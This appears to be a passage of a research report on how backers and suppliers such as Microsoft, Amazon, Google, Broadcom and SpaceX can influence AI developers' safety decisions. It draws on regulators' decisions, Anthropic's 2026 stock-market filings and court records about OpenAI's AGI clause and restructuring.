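OpenAI's account changed during the inquiry. At first it told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence, and that OpenAI alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. This is the only direct statement about safety work in the three decisions. In September 2024, OpenAI described Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs", all redacted, and gave examples of Microsoft using them as leverage. OpenAI had an interest in both accounts. A company that wants to avoid a merger review has reason to play down its investor's power, and by late 2024 OpenAI was planning a restructuring that gave it reason to complain about that power.

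OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over the restructuring to gain more influence. The name of the right and what the influence would be over are redacted. The CMA thought the way Microsoft may have used the right was consistent with a high degree of influence. This is also relevant to oversight, because the restructuring would determine how much power OpenAI's nonprofit kept.

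Even so, the CMA found that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had raised money from other investors, and in January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply most of OpenAI's new computing in exchange for a right of first refusal. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had also allowed Microsoft to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it let that right lapse without using it.

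The inquiry took 15 months, which the law firm Macfarlanes, in *Open and shut*, found puzzling for a case mainly about jurisdiction. The partnership's terms changed during that time, and the scrutiny may have caused some of the changes. Reuters reported that Microsoft gave up its observer seat to stave off antitrust action. If the scrutiny did have this effect, regulators can weaken a backer's influence over a developer without ruling against it.

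The Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal* cites the campaign group Foxglove, which said the CMA's decision not to investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI showed that the government's push for economic growth had "defanged" the regulator. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, said the decision did not give the partnership a "clean bill of health" on competition, according to The Independent's *Competition regulator will not investigate Microsoft partnership with OpenAI*. The European Commission had already decided in 2024 that it could not review Microsoft's investment under EU merger rules.

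Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened its study, told Axios in November 2026, the week Anthropic listed on the stock market, that Amazon's and Google's holdings create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had feared (quoted in Lichtenberg). She was giving an opinion and had no new documents to cite, but the sums had grown. Google's investment had risen from the $2.55 billion reported at the time of the FTC study to about $33 billion. When the CMA found that Google lacked material influence, the investment was less than a tenth of that size.

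## What Anthropic's stock-market filings reveal about its backers

The FTC and the CMA read the partnership agreements in private and blacked out much of what they published. Anthropic later had to publish much of the same material because a company that sells shares to the American public must first describe its business to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026 with 33 exhibits, including several contracts with backers. It had amended the statement three times by 17 November and issued the final prospectus on 19 November, the day its shares began trading.

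Anthropic wrote its stock-market filings for people deciding whether to buy its shares, so they are good evidence of the formal leverage its backers hold but do little to show whether any backer has used it.

### What Amazon and Google own

After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting Class N stock. At the listing price of $83 a share, Lichtenberg values the stakes at about $161 billion and $147 billion. Each is larger than the seven co-founders' combined 12.6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

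Amazon's 14.6% stake can exceed the 12% cap in its contract because the cap applies only to its convertible notes. Some of Amazon's money bought preferred stock, which became Class N shares at the listing. The rest went into the notes, which have a face value of $6.2 billion and can be converted into about 1.84 billion shares at roughly $3.37 each. Amazon can convert them only while its stake stays at or below 12%, but the rule does not stop its preferred stock from converting as well. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, reports that Amazon converted notes into about 293 million shares at the listing. Notes for the other 1.55 billion remain a debt, and Amazon can convert more of them at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap.

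Subtracting the 293 million shares from Amazon's 1.94 billion leaves about 1.64 billion from the preferred stock, or 12.4% of the 13.2 billion shares outstanding. That already exceeds the contract's 12% cap, so Amazon could not have converted any notes if the cap applied to shares outstanding. The contract must therefore use a larger total, probably one that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. If Amazon converted as much as the cap allowed, that total was about 16.1 billion shares, and Amazon's holding would be 14.6% of the shares outstanding.

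Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic if it could convert all its notes, but a cap prevents this. Amazon can waive the cap but chose not to for the listing. Google has a similar limit of 14.99%.

Seven suppliers also bought $26 billion of shares at the listing price in a separate private sale: Google and Nvidia ($10 billion each), AMD ($2.5 billion), Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft ($1 billion each), and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC ($500 million). AMD's purchase counted towards its promise to buy up to $5 billion of stock, made in its July contract to supply Anthropic with hardware. Together the seven purchases came to only 2.4% of the company.

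Anthropic's prospectus describes the company's ties to Amazon and Google mainly among the risks. Neither investor appears in the sections on principal shareholders and dealings with related parties. Cape Fear Advisors points out that both sections define their subjects by voting securities, which leaves out investors with non-voting stock, however much they own.

### Who can make decisions

The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders control Anthropic, so Amazon and Google cannot outvote them. The trust's Class T stock lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic created the trust to help directors balance profit against the public benefit in decisions that could have consequences far beyond the company.

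The founders hold a single Class F share through a company they set up. It carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The percentage is fixed, so the founders don't lose votes when they sell ordinary shares. Rijo found in the exhibits that two charities have given Dario Amodei, the chief executive, irrevocable authority to vote their shares, and that employees receive a class of stock that they lose if they join a competitor. The employee stock votes only on certain matters.

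An investor had a board seat before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, describes the board in early October. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. The trust had the other four seats, but one was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the vacant seat, but until then its directors could not outvote the others.

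Since the listing, the founders' 50.1% has been enough to fill any board seat that the trust doesn't. A backer can probably get a director onto the board only if the founders or the trustees agree, unless a separate agreement promises it a seat. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, reports that the trust can also stop company decisions. It would presumably do this through its directors or the trust agreement, because Class T stock has no vote on general matters.

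This arrangement gives Amazon and Google no formal say in safety decisions such as delaying a model. Management can still respond to commercial pressure, because the founders run the company and have to find the money for its contracts.

### Whether investors can override the trust

The trust's independence depends on who can change its rules. A 2023 account of the design, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), described three ways to amend it:

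- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree to one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe".

The third drew criticism in 2024, when a post called *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. At the time Anthropic had not said how large the supermajority had to be, and a few big investors might have been able to reach it. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that made a milder complaint, rating Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but noting that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

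Under an earlier version of Anthropic's charter, changing the provisions about the trust required a large stockholder vote and the approval of at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so at least three of the trust's four directors would have had to agree. By October 2026, loops could find nothing in the charter that let other shareholders overrule the trust. Converting its Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. loops guessed that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

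Anthropic published the trust agreement as an exhibit three weeks later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the trust has no end date but can be amended, and that the founders lose their control if fewer than three of them remain. The critics were therefore right that the trust is not permanent. The cover of the registration statement explains how the trust elects directors, but not who can amend the trust.

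If the supermajority rule survived, the listing has changed who could use it. If the rule counts votes, Amazon and Google have none, and the founders have just over half, so no supermajority is possible without them. The founders would then be a greater threat to the trust's independence than any investor. If the rule instead counts all shares, including non-voting ones, Amazon and Google hold 28% between them. They would need many allies to reach a threshold of, for example, two-thirds, but the founders could not use a Class F share to stop them. The 2024 criticism is much weaker if the rule counts votes than if it counts all shares.

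### Money and chips that depend on conditions

Some of Anthropic's backers can influence it through conditions on future payments and supplies. Google's $30 billion of milestone funding depends on revenue targets. Amazon's credit facility instead becomes available as Amazon itself delivers computing, and it closes thirty months after Anthropic's listing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up: The Judgment Calls*. Amazon also has an option to invest up to $5 billion more.

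If Anthropic delayed a launch for safety reasons, it could lose some of Google's money, but the delay would not affect Amazon's delivery schedule. A funding promise can therefore depend on milestones without penalising a developer for caution, as long as the milestones measure the backer's performance.

Broadcom's supply of chips comes with a condition similar to Google's. In April 2026 Broadcom told its investors that Anthropic would receive expanded computing capacity from 2027, about 3.5 gigawatts, based on chips that Google designs. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's use of that capacity depends on the company's "continued commercial performance". If the contract is no more precise than that, Broadcom has some room to decide what counts. A drop in sales after a cautious launch could then put part of Anthropic's future computing at risk as well as its funding.

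Broadcom, one of Anthropic's suppliers, is also lending it up to $42 billion through notes. Total rent on the equipment lease is about $125.2 billion over five years, so the notes could cover about a third of it. Because unpaid interest compounds, a $1 billion note grows in five years to about $1.56 billion at the normal 9% rate, or about $1.90 billion at the 13% "Breach Period" rate. Being able to choose whether to declare a breach gives a lender bargaining power. Anthropic warned in its filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026).

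Broadcom has taken on large risks too. On the day Anthropic filed, four financial firms announced a $63 billion deal in which a special purpose vehicle will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) states that Broadcom will provide "residual value support" for the first part of the borrowing, which means it bears losses if the chips prove to be worth less than the lenders expected. It has also guaranteed $29 billion of the debt of another vehicle, which bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Broadcom pushed Anthropic into default, it would have to pay out on its own guarantees, so it has reason to want Anthropic's revenue to keep growing and little reason to cut off the supply of chips.

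### Sales through the cloud providers

Many customers buy Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that these marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. The share was 44% in the first nine months of 2026, down from 48% in the same months of 2025. Anthropic's revenue in those nine months of 2026 was about $33.2 billion, so roughly $14.6 billion came through the marketplaces.

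Anthropic discloses that these arrangements give the cloud providers "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". It also warns that the providers may prioritize their own computing needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". The company calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

A warning like this is weak evidence that any of it has happened. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves against lawsuits from disappointed shareholders, so they have reason to include remote ones. Still, given the marketplace figures, a cloud provider's view of a launch date would carry weight even if the provider had no vote. A provider could hurt Anthropic's sales by giving Claude less prominence on its marketplace, without breaking any promise about supply. It would also lose fees by doing so, and Lichtenberg cites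 a Bloomberg report that those fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026.

### What a three-month pause would cost

The table compares Anthropic's fixed compute commitments to Google and Amazon with its other large compute contracts. The monthly averages are based on even payments, which makes them simple to compare but unrealistic.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
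| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 (88 months) | $1.4 billion |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 (120 months) | $0.9 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | Until June 2033 | About $0.6 billion, counted from November 2026 |
| Broadcom (equipment lease) | About $125.2 billion | Five years | $2.1 billion, partly payable in notes |
| SpaceX | No long-term minimum | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | About $3.1 billion at full delivery |

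Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon total about $2.3 billion a month, or $6.9 billion a quarter. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.96 billion, so the minimum payments would take about 41% of that quarter's revenue.

Anthropic owes that 41% whether or not it pauses, so the cost of a pause depends on what happens to its revenue. If it postponed a new model for three months and kept selling the existing ones, it would lose the extra sales the new model would have brought. Third-quarter revenue was $5.4 billion higher than second-quarter revenue, so a delay that wiped out a quarter's growth of that size would cost about $5.4 billion. It could cost more if customers left for a rival's newer model. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that about 80%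 of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay according to use, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

Withdrawing every model for three months would be far worse, because Anthropic would lose the whole $17 billion and still owe Google and Amazon their $6.9 billion. Its margins are also thin, with an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. A narrower safety decision, such as withdrawing one model or restricting one use, would fall between these two cases.

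Spreading the commitments evenly also understates the near-term bills. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion on commitments of every kind in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, or about $17.5 billion a quarter. That is slightly more than it earned in the third quarter, so the company needs growth to pay for what it has ordered. It tells investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments, and that it expects growth to slow. This is the strongest evidence in the filings that compute contracts put pressure on launch dates, a pressure that doesn't depend on any supplier asking for anything.

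Anthropic's listing raised about $81.3 billion, a small part of which went to existing shareholders who sold, and the private sale raised another $26 billion. Together these would cover about a year and a half of bills at the rate of $69.8 billion a year, even with no revenue. In Aghion and Bolton's terms, Anthropic can afford a delay that a poorer developer could not. But the money is meant for expansion, and spending it on a long pause would leave the company more dependent on its backers afterwards.

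### The SpaceX contracts

SpaceX rents Anthropic more computing per month, measured by price, than the combined monthly average for Google and Amazon. According to Cape Fear Advisors, either company can end the two SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice after an initial period. SpaceX could give notice on the first from January 2027 and have the capacity back by early April. It could give notice on the second from March and have that capacity back by the end of May.

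This right is the clearest case of formal leverage in the documents, because SpaceX could use the chips itself to train Grok and would not have to claim that Anthropic had breached anything. The right also gives some substance to Musk's public remark about reclaiming the compute. If Anthropic can't find replacement computing within three months, it is exposed to what Klein and colleagues call hold-up.

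Some replacements for SpaceX's computing will not arrive that soon. Anthropic's commitments of every kind total about $895 billion, but about $214 billion of that can be terminated or depends on conditions such as a supplier obtaining finance or permits. Nearly all the payments on that part fall after September 2027. Anthropic has other long-term capacity arriving before then, and it has told investors that it plans to replace its short-term computing as cheaper long-term supply comes online. SpaceX's leverage is therefore probably greatest in spring 2027 and should decline as the new data centres open.

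One customer, "Customer B", accounted for $5.03 billion of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or 34.5%. Bloomberg reported in October that the customer is Anthropic, and Anthropic disclosed buying $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the same quarter but didn't name the supplier. If Bloomberg is right, ending the contracts would cost SpaceX about a third of its sales until it found other customers or used the chips for Grok. Anthropic can also give notice, and it has a financial reason to, since it blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing and on matching its employees' donations.

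### What the exhibits leave out

Anthropic marked each redaction in its contracts with [***]. According to Rijo, the missing items include the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the price of each group of chips, the amounts of capacity tied to Amazon's funding, and several conversion prices.

The revenue targets are the most important omission for safety, because the cost of a delay depends on how close the target is. An outsider can read that $30 billion depends on revenue, but only Google and Anthropic can work out whether a six-week delay would put any of it at risk. Anthropic could leave the targets out only because it considers them not material. Materiality depends on what a share buyer needs to know, and a buyer may well care about the $30 billion total but not the date of each target.

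Rijo's list of the October exhibits includes five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, an investors' rights agreement and a chip lease, but no contract for cloud services with Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Any parity clauses of the kind FTC staff described would probably be in those contracts. The list also omits Google's 2022 side letter, which gave the company its right to be consulted. The stock-market listing may have ended that right, or Google may still have it under another agreement.

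## OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft and SoftBank

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders have pieced together the terms of its agreements from company announcements, leaks, investors' filings and court records. The most informative source is the lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early donor, brought against OpenAI, two of its leaders and Microsoft. The jury trial began in California in April 2026, and its exhibits include emails dating back to 2015.

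### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, and its founders were already discussing what say a donor should have over dangerous releases. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an October 2015 email in which Sam Altman proposed a "Safety Board" with Musk and himself as its first two members. Altman called the board the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous.

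In 2017 the founders discussed adding a for-profit company. Musk wanted control of it at first, including the right to appoint four directors, but his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever objected. Musk used his funding as leverage in the dispute over who would govern OpenAI. In August he told his money manager to keep holding back a quarterly donation of $5 million, and in September he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. His co-founders refused to give him control, and he left the board in February 2018.

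OpenAI then needed other funding. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, warned in January 2018 that with a for-profit company "the investors might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". The term sheet Altman sent Musk that August was meant to prevent this. It advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, and stated that the nonprofit's directors owed duties only to the nonprofit. Under the capped-profit structure that OpenAI announced in March 2019, the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. They had limited cash-flow rights and apparently almost no control rights.

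### What Microsoft could block

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). When OpenAI announced the first investment in July 2019, it said that building a product to pay for computing would change its focus. OpenAI would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", mainly through Microsoft. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work.

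The 2019 contract also let Microsoft approve or refuse "Major Decisions", according to court filings reviewed by the technology news site GeekWire. The filings also include testimony from Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on investments, that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI but that its approval rights covered a change in OpenAI's legal structure. Counting only votes and board seats would therefore miss Microsoft's veto.

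There is less evidence that Microsoft had a say over individual launches. In October 2020, after Musk complained about Microsoft's exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3, Altman texted him that OpenAI would "retain autonomy to release our work ourselves". Altman was defending the deal to a critic, so the text is weak evidence of how the partnership worked in practice.

Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion Microsoft had put in.

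### The AGI clause

The licence covered only technology from before AGI, so Microsoft would lose access to later models if OpenAI's board decided that the company had reached AGI. The clause gave the nonprofit a way to keep the most powerful systems out of commercial control, and it gave OpenAI some leverage over its largest backer. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019 because people in the industry thought of AGI as a fantasy.

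The contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This wording, almost identical to that of OpenAI's public charter, left a great deal to the board's judgement. The 2023 investment added a second test. In December 2024 The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors, which Willison (2026) quotes at second hand in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to the documents, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Microsoft's $92 billion target suggests that most of this was meant for Microsoft.

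Under the 2019 wording, the board could have cut Microsoft off because a model was too capable to hand over. The profit test let the board cut Microsoft off only when OpenAI was able to pay its investors in full. A model might be dangerous long before then, for instance because it was good at designing weapons, and Microsoft would still have had a right to it.

In October 2025 the companies took the final decision on whether AGI had been reached away from OpenAI's board. Their new agreement, announced in OpenAI's *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025), required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. It also extended Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement does not explain what these guardrails are. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set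 their own rules for AGI* faulted the companies for not specifying the panel's members, its criteria or the definition it would apply.

The panel's verdict would still have had large financial consequences. OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, and those payments would have ended when the panel confirmed AGI, as would Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it, and such incentives are a poor basis for judging how powerful a system has become.

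On 27 February 2026 the companies stated that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged (OpenAI's *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (2026) is the text). Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI's *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026), dated 27 April, gives these terms:

- Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
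- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap.
- Microsoft stops paying a share of its own revenue to OpenAI.
- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, but they will generally ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

The statement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) came to the same conclusion. This is very probably right, since nothing in the published terms now depends on AGI. The public first saw the original definition of AGI later, when the 36-page contract from 2019 became a trial exhibit, as *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported.

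Without the clause, neither company makes or loses money by calling a system AGI. But OpenAI's nonprofit also lost its only publicly known way to take technology back from the company's largest outside investor.

### Contract terms that governed releases

The wording of the October 2025 announcement also implies that Microsoft's earlier contract terms had restricted what OpenAI could release and whom it could serve. According to the announcement, OpenAI "is now able to" release open-weight models that "meet requisite capability criteria", and it can now give US national security customers access to its models on any cloud.

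Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so publishing one is a safety decision. Microsoft probably wanted to restrict OpenAI's open-weight releases for commercial reasons, because free models compete with the ones it sells, but the restriction would still have made OpenAI more cautious. The companies have not disclosed the capability criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether the criteria limit the release of dangerous models or only protect Microsoft's sales.

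The rule that products ship first on Azure is a weaker version of the parity terms that FTC staff described. OpenAI could still start with a small trial on its own service if that service ran on Azure, but it ordinarily could not start with one on Amazon's cloud.

### Why the restructuring needed Microsoft and SoftBank

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would end the capped-profit structure. Investors in the new company would have ordinary shares with no limit on what they could earn. OpenAI called the plan Project Watershed internally.

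In 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank led a large funding round for OpenAI. The round depended on OpenAI completing its restructuring by the end of the year, according to court filings that GeekWire read. OpenAI could not restructure without Microsoft's approval, so Microsoft could also block SoftBank's money. This is close to the hold-up problem that Klein and colleagues illustrated with a printing press. Microsoft did not need to make threats, because each month without an agreement brought the deadline closer. Microsoft's veto was probably the unnamed right over the restructuring that OpenAI had raised with the CMA.

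Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed about how much OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued it at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A low valuation presumably suited Microsoft, because its capped claim would then be a larger share of the company. On 11 September 2025 the two companies signed a memorandum that gave them 45 days to settle the details. The public version, Microsoft (2025), is a few sentences long and discloses no terms, but refers to a "shared commitment to safety". Fortune reported that Microsoft's shares rose 2.4% in after-hours trading. By then OpenAI had also signed a large cloud deal with Oracle, which gave it another source of computing but did not remove the veto.

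The restructuring closed on 28 October. Microsoft's stake fell from 32.5% before the recent funding rounds to about 27% after them, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing, and OpenAI gained the right to develop some products with other companies.

Microsoft had a veto, negotiated over it and received something of value, which is good evidence that it used its position. It is harder to judge whether Microsoft got more than it would have without the veto, because OpenAI needed a great deal of computing anyway and might have bought much of it from Microsoft.

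### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both supervise charities and could have sued to stop a nonprofit from giving up its assets for less than they were worth.

The first plan would have left the nonprofit with little to oversee. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, says that plan would have produced an ordinary public benefit corporation alongside a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety. Under the final plan, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the company but owns only about 26% of it. According to a lawyers' summary on Mondaq, the foundation alone can appoint and remove the company's directors.

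The signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) goes further on safety. Under the company's charter, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to weigh both. The agreement also stops the company from changing its charter in ways that single out the foundation's special shares. These shares are called Class N, like Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they are meant to protect the foundation's role as overseer.

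The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can review OpenAI's technology and stop a product's release. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must stay off the company's board. OpenAI had a year to arrange this, and it must also give the state advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

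The separation matters because without it the same people could sit on both boards and oversee themselves, but a minimum of two independent directors is low. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the foundation's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 is a counterexample, although it reversed the decision within days.

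The California rule applies to directors, but a finance chief who wants to protect a funding target can still influence what they are told, for example by presenting a delay as a commercial matter. The two attorneys general would probably be responsible for enforcing the rule, but they would first have to learn that a safety decision had been made for financial reasons.

### How far the funders shaped the oversight body

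The funders most clearly affected whether and when OpenAI restructured. SoftBank's condition set a deadline, and OpenAI removed its profit cap because new investors wanted ordinary shares. OpenAI had announced its restructuring plan before SoftBank's round, but SoftBank made abandoning the plan very expensive.

The court filings, as reported, don't show SoftBank or Microsoft asking for a weaker safety committee. The condition was that the restructuring should close, whatever powers the nonprofit had afterwards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that his office had investigated OpenAI's "initial plan" and then a revised one, and had "secured concessions" on safety. Bonta has an interest in taking credit, but the plan did change in the direction the states wanted, and OpenAI had little commercial reason to restrict its directors on safety. The deadline probably helped the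 states too, since a long court case could have made OpenAI miss it.

Microsoft influenced OpenAI's nonprofit board more directly on the question of AGI. Until October 2025, the board could by contract decide that OpenAI had reached AGI, which would end Microsoft's access to new models. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI first gave an outside panel a check on that decision and later made the decision irrelevant. The board agreed to both changes, and OpenAI received concessions in return. Even so, an investor negotiated the removal of a power from the body that was supposed to restrain commercial interests, and the attorneys general did not restore it.

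### Shares tied to chips and cloud spending

Since 2025 OpenAI has spread its dependence over more suppliers, several of which are also investors. Amazon's deal of February 2026 is the best documented, because Amazon is a listed company and had to report it. Amazon (2026) disclosed a promise to buy $35 billion of OpenAI shares, in addition to $15 billion due by the end of March, and attached the contract, OpenAI's *Equity Commitment* (2026). Amazon announced that on the same day OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on its cloud over eight years and to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Amazon's total investment of $50 billion could cover half of that new spending.

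Amazon can buy the remaining shares at any time, but it is obliged to only if there is a stock-market listing or a "Mandatory Funding Event". Amazon has five business days to pay after a Mandatory Funding Event, but GeekWire found that the published contract redacts the definition of that event. The obligation expires at the end of 2028, or earlier if a separate collaboration agreement between the companies ends. That agreement is private, so outsiders don't know what would terminate it.

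The hidden event could create different pressures depending on what it is. A revenue target would make a delayed launch costly, as Google's targets do for Anthropic. A technical milestone would reward OpenAI for building a more capable model sooner. Some journalists guessed that the event was AGI, but Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". That rules out an AGI clause like Microsoft's, but the deal could still include a payment for reaching a lesser capability.

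Chip makers have similar financial ties to OpenAI. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed its systems. In February 2026 it contributed $30 billion to the same funding round as Amazon, and SoftBank put in another $30 billion. In October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's main rival, instead gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, in steps that depend on OpenAI's purchases of AMD chips and on AMD's share price. This gives AMD no say in OpenAI, but OpenAI would receive fewer of the shares if it decided to train fewer or smaller models.

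### What remains private

The table gives the best public source for each of the main terms.

| Term | Agreed | Best public source |
|---|---|---|
| Licence limited to technology from before AGI | 2019 | OpenAI's announcement, July 2019 |
| Contract's definition of AGI | 2019 | Trial exhibit, 2026 |
| Microsoft's veto over major decisions | 2019 | Testimony in Musk's lawsuit, reported January 2026 |
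| AGI tied to about $100 billion of profit | 2023 | Leaked investor documents, December 2024 |
| Expert panel; licence extended to 2032 | October 2025 | Joint announcement the same day |
| Amazon's $35 billion promise | February 2026 | Amazon's filing the same day, with the triggers blacked out |
| Cap on revenue payments to Microsoft | April 2026 | Joint announcement the same day, without the amount |

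The companies now announce changes sooner, but they choose what to disclose. For example, they did not publish the cap on OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cap at $38 billion and projects that OpenAI will reach it around 2028. Microsoft would then earn nothing more from OpenAI's sales through this arrangement, and its interest in launch dates would come mainly from its shares in OpenAI and its own cloud business. The companies have also never confirmed the percentage OpenAI pays, as TechCrunch's *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* noted.

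Prospective investors receive information about OpenAI that the public does not. In March 2026 CNBC obtained a document from OpenAI's funding round with a long list of risks. In it, OpenAI wrote that its business could be harmed if Microsoft changed or ended their partnership, according to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*. OpenAI called this a standard legal warning. The two companies amended the partnership within seven weeks of the report.

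A prospectus would answer some of these questions. OpenAI confidentially filed a draft with the SEC in June 2026, and the draft was still private in early December. US rules let a company keep such a draft private until 15 days before it starts marketing its shares to investors. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that Altman called the autumn of 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public". The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

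The delay also postpones one of the two events that require Amazon to pay its $35 billion. OpenAI has cut its latest funding round from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The undisclosed trigger for Amazon's payment matters more to OpenAI's decisions as raising money elsewhere gets harder. Anthropic blacked out Google's revenue targets in its own exhibits, so even OpenAI's prospectus may not reveal that trigger.

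## Disputes in which backers and safety decisions pulled apart

Microsoft had a written right to veto OpenAI's restructuring, and court records show what it got in exchange for the veto. In five other disputes, the backer often had no formal right to decide anything, and the public learned what it did from testimony, leaks or a social media post.

### Microsoft and the dismissal of Sam Altman

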